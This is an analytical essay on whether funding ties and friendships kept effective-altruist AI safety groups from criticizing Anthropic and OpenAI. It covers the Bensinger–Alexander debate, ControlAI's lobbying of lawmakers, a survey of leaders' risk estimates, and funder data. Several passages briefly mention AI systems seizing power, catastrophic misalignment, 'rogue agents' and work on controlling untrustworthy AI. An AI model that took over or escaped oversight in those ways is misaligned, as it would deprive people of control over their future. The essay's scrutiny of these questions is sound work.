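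The example works less well if the people in the group are the altruists they say they are, because altruists are supposed to count benefits to everyone. By that standard, losing 3 percent of a year's budget means losing about eleven days of work, and the group should publish its criticism whenever it expects this to do more good than eleven days of its usual research. The loss is even smaller if the funder would give the money to another good group instead. So the arithmetic explains the behavior of people protecting an organization better than that of people protecting the world, though a director who believes in the organization's work can easily confuse the two aims.

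Anthropic's IPO may give safety groups a new source of donations. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the company now employs many new billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. A safety group hoping for their donations would be seeking money that came from the company it was supposed to watch.

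### Williams and AI Frontiers

On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with the companies building AI, and are too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants humanists to take the lead.

Being close to the companies and being willing to hand the future to AI are separate charges, and the second weakens the case for capture. Closeness creates conflicts of interest, but someone sincerely willing to hand the future to AI because of their values might go easy on the companies without having money or friends at stake. The more effective altruists think this way, the less their ties to the companies explain the silence.

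Williams's publisher, AI Frontiers, also has an interest in the dispute. It presents itself as a platform for debate among experts with a wide range of views. CAIS supports it, and Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief. The day before Williams's article came out, opponents of Anthropic released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". CAIS announced in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), that it had joined a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, the CAIS newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that CAIS had led the effort, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival AI company xAI.

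Williams may still be right about the movement. But if Open Philanthropy's ties are a reason to distrust its judgment of Anthropic, the same reasoning applies to a site whose backer was campaigning against Anthropic that week.

### A motive is not an effect

The evidence so far shows that people had reasons to keep quiet, but not that they would have said more without those reasons. A funder's friendships could be a serious conflict of interest and still not have changed what its grantees said, if they already thought the companies were doing a decent job.

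The ties may also result from people's beliefs. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is unusually careful has good reason to work there, invest in it and make friends with its staff. That person would have been gentle with Anthropic even before forming those ties.

In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same network, accusing effective altruists of using their philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI. On that account, the movement's money made groups more outspoken. Knowing who funds whom isn't enough to tell whether the money encouraged speech or discouraged it.

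Scott Alexander used a better test of a claim about motives in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which responds to people who think AI companies warn of extinction to raise their stock price or win favorable regulation. He checked whether people without the supposed motive also saw the danger. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander also found that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had AI companies.

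Anyone can put the same questions to the capture argument. Among groups that think AI equally dangerous, do those with ties to the companies or their friends criticize less than those without? And do people become more outspoken when their ties end? The four mechanisms predict different things:

| Mechanism | Private views compared with public ones | When the tie ends |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pressure | Harsher | They speak up and can say who silenced them |
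| Self-censorship | Harsher | They speak up |
| Selection of agreeable people | The same | Little changes |
| Sincere change of belief | The same | Little changes at first, though their views may drift back |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters two months later. Leaving may have freed him to speak, but he quit over safety concerns, so a change of mind may have caused both the departure and the speech.

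An EA Forum commenter with no inside knowledge suggested that the silence also reflects temperament, because many effective altruists prefer quiet research and policy work to loud protest. The same commenter wondered about sunk costs. The movement had put money into OpenAI and sent its members to work on the companies' safety teams, so turning against the companies would have meant admitting a large mistake. Reluctance to admit it would bias people's judgment even if no funder or employer could punish them.

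Some people in AI safety did speak out. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, as did Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies had captured the whole field, but they fit better with a narrower version of the argument, in which the groups with the most to lose say the least. Habryka had written two years earlier that MIRI could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, so Soares had little funding to lose there. A signature from the head of a group that still got most of its budget from Open Philanthropy would be stronger evidence against capture.

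## Whether groups hid their views or held milder ones

The dispute over EA's silence is partly about what its leaders believed, because it would be unfair to accuse a group of hiding a criticism it never held. Rob Bensinger and Scott Alexander publicly debated what those leaders believed in April 2026.

### The April 2026 exchange

Bensinger had said on X that he thought it only about 55 percent likely that EA's effect on AI risk had been positive. When asked what the bad part was, he cited the money and staff that the movement had supplied to two leading AI companies, then criticized how effective altruists talk. In his view, many of them chose their words to look credible and keep their influence instead of simply saying what they thought, and they appealed to modesty to dismiss unwelcome views.

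Bensinger attributed three beliefs to Dario Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". The first was that good scientists don't speculate about dangers they can't yet observe. The second was that people who doubt alignment must prove it will fail, while people who want an international agreement must prove governments can manage one. Bensinger thought this was backwards, because in ordinary engineering the builder has to show the design is safe. The third was that people worried about AI should play down their worries now to have influence later.

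Alexander replied that this was untrue. Apart from Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire, he hadn't seen effective altruists lie much or even be particularly shy about their beliefs. Holden Karnofsky had put the chance of disaster at 50 percent on his personal blog, and said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI development. Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished the world had five to ten more years. Neither had said that every plan except a pause was hopeless, and Alexander thought this was because neither believed it.

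Bensinger answered that a determined reader can always find an alarming sentence. He wanted to look at Anthropic's average statement, giving more weight to the most prominent ones. Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate when an interviewer asked him on stage, and Anthropic put no such warning on its front page. Amodei had spoken to lawmakers of the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" and suggested approaching them through more immediate ones. This is Bensinger's best evidence, because calling the risks distant conflicts with Amodei's expectation of extremely powerful AI within a few years.

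The percentages are also hard to compare. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, believed Amodei put the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5 percent. Alexander largely accepted this but thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. If both are right, Amodei's 25 percent was sincere, but a listener who took it for the chance of AI seizing power would have misunderstood him.

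Most of this exchange concerned how Anthropic talks about AI. It produced less evidence about how EA groups talk about Anthropic, which is the subject of the complaint against them. Alexander granted that Open Philanthropy was careful about its public wording. Bensinger said he didn't object to care itself, but that Open Philanthropy and Anthropic worried about sounding alarmist when they should have worried about sounding reassuring. The two men disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy's wording misled anyone.

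Alexander also directed the charge back at MIRI, writing that it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, helped to interest Sam Altman and Elon Musk in AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. He said that if MIRI had thought harder about publicity, it might have foreseen that investors would be drawn to the talk of immense power and miss the warning that AI could destroy the world. He felt like "a chump" for cooperating with people who spent their energy attacking other safety advocates. Bensinger called the story about MIRI a myth and said that the fear of speeding up AI had constrained everything he wrote in his 13 years there.

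Shlegeris thought both posts were confused about who believed what. He wrote that Bensinger's description partly fitted Anthropic's leaders but not the people who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, such as Karnofsky and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. They had spent years thinking through how superintelligence might go wrong, and he had never felt pressure from them to play down his concerns. As he understood it, people who wanted MIRI to have less influence mainly thought it was mistaken and communicated badly. But he rejected Alexander's claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining its allies, saying its staff criticized other people's plans because they thought those plans were bad. He added that some effective altruists equivocate about their beliefs, though Open Philanthropy's AI staff did so less than many others.

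Shlegeris talks to these people regularly, and he guessed that Bensinger had spent fewer than 40 hours discussing any of this with them. That makes Shlegeris a better witness to their beliefs than Bensinger, though not an impartial one. He conceded that if they agreed with Bensinger's description in private and denied it in public, outsiders would have to sort through confusing private evidence, but he doubted that it would support Bensinger.

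Oliver Habryka thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people, since almost none of the people Shlegeris listed still worked at the funder. He thought Bensinger's description was exaggerated but reasonably close to the views of Anthropic's leadership, and probably to those of Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He accepted that more of the people a level below them had reasonable beliefs. Open Philanthropy's management may therefore have hidden its views even if its researchers did not.

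Two participants tried to settle the matter by asking ChatGPT to search Cotra's writings for signs that she favored playing down the risk. One got back little more than caveats, including a request that readers not share a draft forecast widely. The other, Habryka, reworded the belief in more neutral terms and got a "strong yes". Cotra had been cautious about sharing the draft partly because she worried that a polished report would attract more interest in building powerful AI. Whether readers see such a request as concealment or prudence depends on whether they already trust her.

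Bensinger and Alexander each conceded some points but kept their main claims. Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he intended and for not clearly separating Amodei's current views from habits he saw across EA. Alexander withdrew his charge against MIRI because he had mistaken remarks by some of its communications staff for the organization's position.

### A difference in confidence

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had already offered an explanation that doesn't assume the groups hid their views. Yudkowsky says that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Effective altruists more often say that the outcome is hard to predict, the chance of disaster is worryingly high, and the world isn't prepared. Yudkowsky seemed to think they chose the milder message largely because it was more acceptable in polite company. Muehlhauser replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed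 mainly about how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology arriving in poorly understood circumstances.

He distinguished his inside view, the conclusion he reaches from the arguments themselves, from his overall view, which also accounts for how similar predictions have fared and what other thoughtful people believe. Since 2010, his inside view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone probably dies or loses most of their power. Overall, he is more agnostic and hasn't consistently thought this outcome probable.

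Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's own reasoning gives a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, while the colleagues she respects average 20 percent. If she weights the two equally, her overall estimate is 45 percent. She might give a friend her own reasoning and say that everyone will probably die, then use her overall estimate in a report and write that they probably won't. Both statements would be sincere, but a friend who read the report might conclude that she had toned down her view for her employer.

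Nobody else can check Muehlhauser's account of his own motives. But he also urged people who agreed with Yudkowsky to argue their case "loudly and repeatedly", and called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, so it's unlikely that he was trying to keep the alarm down.

His explanation works better for warnings about AI than for criticism of companies. It explains why a group says AI "might" cause a catastrophe where MIRI says it "will", but not why a group says nothing about a company's broken promise. A group can criticize a broken promise without being certain that AI will cause a catastrophe.

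### Influence and plain speech

In 2024, Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, described a habit that might lead people to guard their words even without pressure from funders or employers. He argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, preferring job and grant applicants who worry about AI, withholding research, and recruiting students. He did not mean that these people were selfish, or even that their strategies were wrong, since nobody achieves much without some power.

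Ngo thought that AI safety sought power more than most other kinds of advocacy. Its members judge actions by their results, and power is useful for almost any result. They believe that time is short and that the rest of the world won't act until it is too late. They have also focused on elites. But outsiders can't easily tell whether someone wants influence to save the world or for its own sake, so they resist in either case. Ngo said this resistance had already appeared in attacks on billionaire philanthropy and in articles that treated AI safety as a conspiracy. To reduce it, he recommended more work that people would see as legitimate, including informing the public.

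This supports Bensinger's case, because a community that values influence so highly always has a reason to avoid offending the powerful. It also counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, because the same people might have spoken just as carefully if Open Philanthropy had never funded them and none of their friends had worked at Anthropic.

Gabriel Alfour is more accusatory about the same habit. He designed the strategy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), he writes that for a decade the community has kept producing alternatives to telling the public and politicians that AI might kill everyone. A worried investor could put money into Anthropic, an engineer could join a company's safety department, and a policy expert could join a think tank that almost never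 mentioned extinction to policymakers. Each choice was defensible on its own, but he argues that together they delayed the warning by about ten years. He thinks it is dishonest for people in AI policy who believe in extinction risk not to make that abundantly clear.

Experts had told ControlAI that extinction and superintelligence lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can respectably discuss. In late 2024, ControlAI began cold-emailing British lawmakers anyway and briefing those who agreed to meet. By the time Alfour wrote, it had briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 had backed its campaign. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries by March.

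*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-writer, gives the fullest account of the British campaign. Both writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They report that 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and roughly 48.5 percent of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after meeting them. That figure covers only politicians willing to take a meeting, so ControlAI couldn't expect the same rate among the others.

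A skeptical commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 supporters. The commenter searched for public remarks on AI by five of them and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the search found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes or data centers. A parliamentary motion on another AI issue had recently drawn 33 signatures, which suggested that a few dozen members would sign most things critical of AI. Alfour replied that he was showing that the experts had been wrong about what politicians were willing to hear, not reporting on ControlAI's effectiveness.

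He seems to be right about that. The campaign has also moved from a general statement to demanding a ban. ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour member Alex Sobel introduced, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Politicians could evidently discuss the subject without embarrassment, but that doesn't show whether plain speech will produce a law sooner than quieter work would.

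It also doesn't show that the experts were wrong when the supposed decade of avoidance began, because ControlAI only started briefing lawmakers two years after the release of ChatGPT. The evidence Alfour most often shows lawmakers is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from 2023, which he values because company chief executives signed it along with leading academics. Open conflict with the companies might have prevented those signatures. A commenter who briefs European policymakers thought the dispute about tone missed the point, because roughly 88 percent of the policymakers they dealt with had never had a conversation about the risk.

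ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement that calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. The statement names no company and mentions the chief executives of leading AI companies only as people who take the danger seriously. So even this deliberately blunt campaign did not ask politicians to accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of wrongdoing.

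### What leaders said when asked

If EA's leaders are quiet because they are not very worried, they should give low estimates of the danger when they have little reason to pretend. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and thinkers who work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees for the probability that humans would go extinct or permanently lose control of their future before 2100. They anonymously published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

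The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people put the figure at 70 percent or higher. These are high estimates by any ordinary standard, though most were well below Yudkowsky's near certainty. Karnofsky's public estimate of 50 percent would be toward the high end of this group, and Amodei's 25 percent would be at the median, if both men meant the same thing as the respondents. On this evidence, their public estimates were no lower than those their peers gave anonymously.

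The question combined extinction and permanent disempowerment, which people may rate very differently. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Others counted only a future in which human values had disappeared. People who answered 25 percent could therefore have meant different things.

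The sample shows what these 59 people were willing to report, but not what the whole field believes. People who think AI is safe have little reason to attend a summit on existential risk, which pushes the risk estimates up. The organizers may also have invited too few people from MIRI's side of the debate, which would push the estimates down. One critic estimated that the circle behind the invitations represented perhaps 30 percent of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Anyone who wanted to hide their views could also have refused to share their answers. If 20 others had refused and all of them put the risk above 50 percent, the median with them included would be between 25 and 50 percent.

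The respondents also differed from MIRI over which danger most needed attention. 73 percent wanted the community to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. As a group, they very slightly favored spending less on preventing AI itself from taking over, mainly because those who expected advanced AI later wanted to cut back. Some of them may have thought this work already had enough money. But a leader who mostly fears an AI-backed dictatorship has a sincere reason to talk about AI differently from Yudkowsky.

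Other answers fit Alfour's complaint. The organizers asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy ranked near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen. In memos written for the summit, attendees widely agreed that companies' voluntary safety commitments needed independent oversight. These leaders evidently did not think the movement had done enough to press governments and companies.

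But the organizers asked about risk, timing and spending, not what people thought of OpenAI or Anthropic. Two people who both put the risk at 25 percent can disagree about Anthropic. One may think the risk would be 30 percent without the company and want to protect it, while the other thinks it would be 20 percent and wants to stop the company.

Alexander and Habryka disagreed in this way. Alexander imagined a world without Anthropic as a race between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with hardly any serious alignment work at any of them. Habryka imagined what more than 200 worried people could have done if they hadn't gone to work at Anthropic, such as drafting treaties and explaining the danger to legislators. Each compared the real Anthropic with a world that nobody can observe, and they could disagree without either thinking the other was lying about the size of the risk.

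People at Anthropic became more outspoken a few months later. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, had complained that an essay by Amodei gave the impression that the company was handling the problem adequately, and he expected that many of its safety staff didn't believe this. Later public statements support his guess. In September 2026 a former employee warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and current staff publicly agreed (Welch 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). One of the company's top researchers put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

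Amodei now argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that he became convinced over the preceding few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. The dates fit his account of changing his mind. In the earlier remarks that Alexander quoted, he said that he wanted more time and blamed foreign rivals for the hurry. A critic could argue that he had wanted more time all along and had only now decided to ask for it, but he had already disclosed that wish.

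### What each explanation predicts

If groups held back in public because they could do more in private, there should be traces of private criticism that worked. A company might have changed a draft policy or dropped a practice after a group objected, and people on both sides should remember who asked for it. Private criticism that achieved nothing would suggest that the groups were sincere but their strategy failed. Bensinger describes one such objection, though this is only his recollection. He says that when MIRI privately voiced early doubts about OpenAI, people told it that supporting Altman and Musk was crucial because Demis Hassabis of DeepMind couldn't be trusted.

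If groups were captured, they should criticize least the companies they have the closest ties to. Habryka estimates that about 55 percent of the safety talent in EA works at Anthropic, weighting people by how able he thinks they are, though another participant doubted the figure. If it is even roughly right, a large share of the people best placed to criticize Anthropic work there. But honest disagreement predicts a similar pattern, because people who admire Anthropic are more likely to work there. A better test is to compare how one group treats two companies that have done the same thing. If it condemns OpenAI for breaking a promise and excuses Anthropic for breaking a similar one, its general view of AI risk can't explain the difference. The difference could come from its ties to Anthropic or from a sincere belief that Anthropic is more trustworthy.

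If the groups sincerely held milder views, their private views should match their public ones. The summit survey partly tests this for views on the danger of AI, and the leaders' anonymous answers were no more alarming than what Karnofsky and Amodei had said in public. To test it for views on the companies, a researcher could ask the same leaders anonymously whether OpenAI and Anthropic make the world safer, then compare their answers with what their organizations publish. Much harsher private answers would show that the groups' public views were not sincere. If the answers matched, the leaders would not have been hiding their views, though friendship and money could still have shaped those views.

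## Funding ties and what happened to grantees who criticized

Most groups that study AI risk outside the companies depend on donations. The largest share comes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy during most of the events below.

### Who pays for AI safety

These are estimates of what the largest funders give to AI safety, in millions of dollars, based on public grants and the funders' own announcements:

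| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Its main donors invested in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | 60 | 350 | None reported |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Its donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | Invested in Anthropic |
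| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Its donor, Eric Schmidt, invested in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Owns a large part of OpenAI |
| Five smaller funders | 19 | at least 30 | Varies |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and is forecast to provide about 56 percent in 2026. The table counts some dollars twice, because funders give to one another, and leaves out what the companies spend on their own safety teams. The 2026 forecast of about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving also looks too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Spending the other half on AI safety would leave nothing for farm animals or pandemics.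 If Coefficient Giving instead spends $700 million on AI safety, its share falls to about 47 percent.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety funding at over 50 percent in early 2025. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives 30 to 40 percent, based on about $336 million since 2017, but Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 alone exceed that total. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile account, counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants as spending on long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety. The $490 million is close to the figure in the table.

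A director deciding whether to publish something cares more about the funder's share of the group's budget than about its share of the field. Todd thought many organizations got roughly 80 percent of their money from this one source. Such a group can't easily replace that funder, since all the other donors in the 2025 column combined gave less than half as much.

### The investors' stakes

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first investment round, in 2021. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt joined, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. The funders connected to these four investors provided about 86 percent of the 2025 money in the table.

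A newcomer to the EA Forum was baffled to learn of such investments after listening to AI podcasts for a couple of years. A regular replied that anyone could find the facts with a basic search. Another reader thought people seldom mentioned the investments because they didn't consider them a big deal.

Moskovitz was also a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, no longer own their stake in the company. They moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). They did so in early 2025, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). A spokesman said the couple wanted to avoid profiting personally from a sale, but he declined to name the nonprofit.

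The transfer may not have removed the financial tie between Anthropic and the couple's causes. The couple had promised in 2010 to give away at least half their wealth, so even before 2025 a rise in Anthropic's value would largely have meant more money for those causes, and it still may. If the unnamed nonprofit funds AI safety work, its budget for that work will rise and fall with the company's share price, but outsiders can't check whether it funds such work. The transfer also came too late to affect the years that critics complain about most, from 2021 to 2024.

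Moskovitz now criticizes Anthropic in public, so a grantee who makes the same criticism in 2026 is agreeing with the donor. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". Someone who discussed it with him objected that an investment looks like an endorsement and can make it socially harder to criticize the company later. But Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, veto committees and off-switches. These would all restrict Anthropic, which he partly owns, so his giving doesn't look like an attempt to protect the company.

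He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores twelve AI companies on their safety practices. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic still came first, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings. SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The repeated cuts suggest that SaferAI is not afraid to criticize its donor's company, though a suspicious reader could see the top ranking as flattery.

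### Recommending a grant and paying for it

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, paid for most of them. According to Oliver Habryka, the foundation once accepted practically every recommendation, so people could treat the two organizations as one, but by late 2024 they no longer could.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. His team went on recommending such work to other donors. He said the exclusion had fuzzy boundaries and was far narrower than Habryka had claimed. He also said his team had millions of dollars available for right-of-center projects but had found few good enough to support.

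The same difference can affect critics. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it, but he guessed that Good Ventures was much less tolerant and that publicly attacking the foundation or Moskovitz could cost someone a grant. This would make sense even if everyone behaved reasonably. A grant officer who has read a critic's research can value it despite the rudeness, but a donor who has never read it mostly notices the rudeness, and newspapers name the donor. Habryka was guessing about people who criticize the donors, though, and a critic of OpenAI gives Good Ventures no such personal reason to refuse a grant.

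The foundation's refusal matters less if Open Philanthropy can find the money elsewhere. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, especially for his own team, which covers AI governance and policy, and pointed to a project with several outside donors. Habryka calculated that the project brought in about $20 million a year from other donors. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million, compared with about $600 million a year from Good Ventures. By his figures, outside money would pass 5 percent only if there were three projects of that size. He conceded that the foundation's share could be substantially lower in AI policy, which is the work most likely to involve criticizing a company.

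### Good Ventures' exit in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, or under $30 million based on Habryka's figure for its yearly giving. The announcement didn't name them. A commenter listed wild animal welfare, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, the possible moral status of digital minds, and gene editing. Todd later added many Republican-leaning think tanks and organizations tied to the rationalist community, including LessWrong and MIRI.

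Good Ventures explained that it wanted to support fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had time for. Moskovitz added in the comments that every cause took some of his energy, and that causes he wasn't convinced by took more. For example, he hadn't yet been persuaded that money for insects did more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs. As one of the country's largest Democratic donors, he was also anxious about retribution for his political work.

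None of these reasons concerns criticism of AI companies. Moskovitz's wish to avoid having to defend unusual causes explains all the cuts. A wish to protect Anthropic might explain the cuts to MIRI, which wants the companies to stop building superintelligence, and to the team that runs LessWrong, where people post much of the criticism, but it would not explain the cut to shrimp welfare.

The decision may still have made people more careful. Habryka told Moskovitz about its effects on others, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had produced "a chilling effect", which he said he hadn't intended and would try to reduce. Grantees who don't know exactly why others lost their funding may avoid anything that seems likely to annoy the donor, including criticism he wouldn't have minded.

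Good Ventures has since reversed part of the exit. In October 2025 it again opened its funding to work on digital minds and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new grant program with about $20 million in expected grants in its first year. Moskovitz is one of its initial funders. Few people had criticized his giving as persistently as Habryka, so his support for the program is evidence against a lasting blacklist of critics.

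### Habryka's list

During the 2024 presidential campaign, Habryka tried to list everyone Open Philanthropy would no longer fund. He named MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, his own Lightcone, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Applied Rationality, and several programs that teach reasoning to teenagers. He also listed thirteen people he credited with creating or shaping the field, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and thought none of them could get money. He later clarified that he meant money for the work they considered most important.

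The list is poor evidence that people lose grants for criticizing AI companies. It includes Andrew Critch, who had asked people to vilify OpenAI less. Habryka's best guess was that Scott Alexander, the best-known defender of restraint toward the companies, couldn't get funding either. But he named Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, as a good one that Open Philanthropy had funded fairly recently, and Grace had argued at length for slowing AI down.

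Some of his guesses have turned out to be wrong. He thought, though he was quite uncertain, that Redwood Research would fail if it applied. Redwood's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. But in November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million, more than twelve times its 2024 spending, TNW reports. The grant shows that an outsider could infer little from a year without one. It doesn't show that the funder welcomes attacks on the companies, because Redwood's work on controlling untrustworthy AI is useful to them.

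Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, listed several ordinary reasons a good organization might not get funded. It may be trying to rely on other donors, its extra work may fall just short of the funder's standard, or it may be waiting for someone to look at its application. The wait could be long. After roughly tripling its staff, Open Philanthropy's technical safety team increased its giving from about $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, but even then it had only three people investigating grants. Some of the groups that looked blacklisted in 2024 may have been waiting for review.

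Habryka didn't think criticism of the companies was the main problem. Open Philanthropy "used to be really crazy about this", he wrote, but had become more reasonable. He believed it no longer minded attacks on OpenAI, because the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 had already ruined their relationship. He thought criticizing Anthropic was still slightly risky if the critic said outright that the company was harmful or should stop, but that mixing praise and complaint was fine. If he was right, grantees could object to a particular policy but had reason to avoid asking whether Anthropic should exist.

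One commenter also reported hearing a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies because it feared the effect on Anthropic. Another participant asked for specific cases, and nobody in the exchange gave one. People who had lost a grant this way might not want to describe it on a public website and risk the next one, so the lack of an answer doesn't prove that nothing happened. But the claim is still hearsay, with no named grantee, date or sum of money.

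The Center for AI Safety is the best-documented case of a financially dependent group speaking out. It got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. In 2023 it published a statement on extinction risk that a LessWrong commenter thought the funder's circle would have suppressed. The center's later campaign against Anthropic is a harder test, but it began only in November 2026, too recently to know whether it will affect the center's grants.

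### Muehlhauser's list

Muehlhauser posted his list of critical staff and grantees around the start of 2025. He called it a convenience sample, meaning that his colleague gathered whatever was easy to find. It has 32 entries:

| Entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts on X by four members of Open Philanthropy's staff | 6 |
| Posts on X by grantees and others | 21 |
| Posts on X by two journalists, included by mistake | 2 |
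| An essay on Anthropic's interpretability research | 1 |
| An index grading several companies on safety, with grantees among the graders | 1 |
| An open letter on the right of AI companies' staff to warn the public, with grantees among the signatories | 1 |

Habryka asked whether the journalist Kelsey Piper was a grantee or employee. Muehlhauser's colleague checked again and found that neither Piper nor the other journalist, Sigal Samuel, belonged on the list. Muehlhauser removed both and added a post by the grantee Matt Reardon, which leaves 31 entries. Habryka also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money. Muehlhauser replied that the funder had supported ARC before and would consider doing so again. Neyman can therefore reasonably stay on a list of people the funder tolerates, but he is a weak example of someone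 risking a grant.

Most items on the list are social media posts by individuals. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, wrote six, and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, wrote two. These posts are the closest on the list to an organization taking a position, since a leader's views are hard to separate from the group's. Neel Nanda, who wrote two more, worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic.

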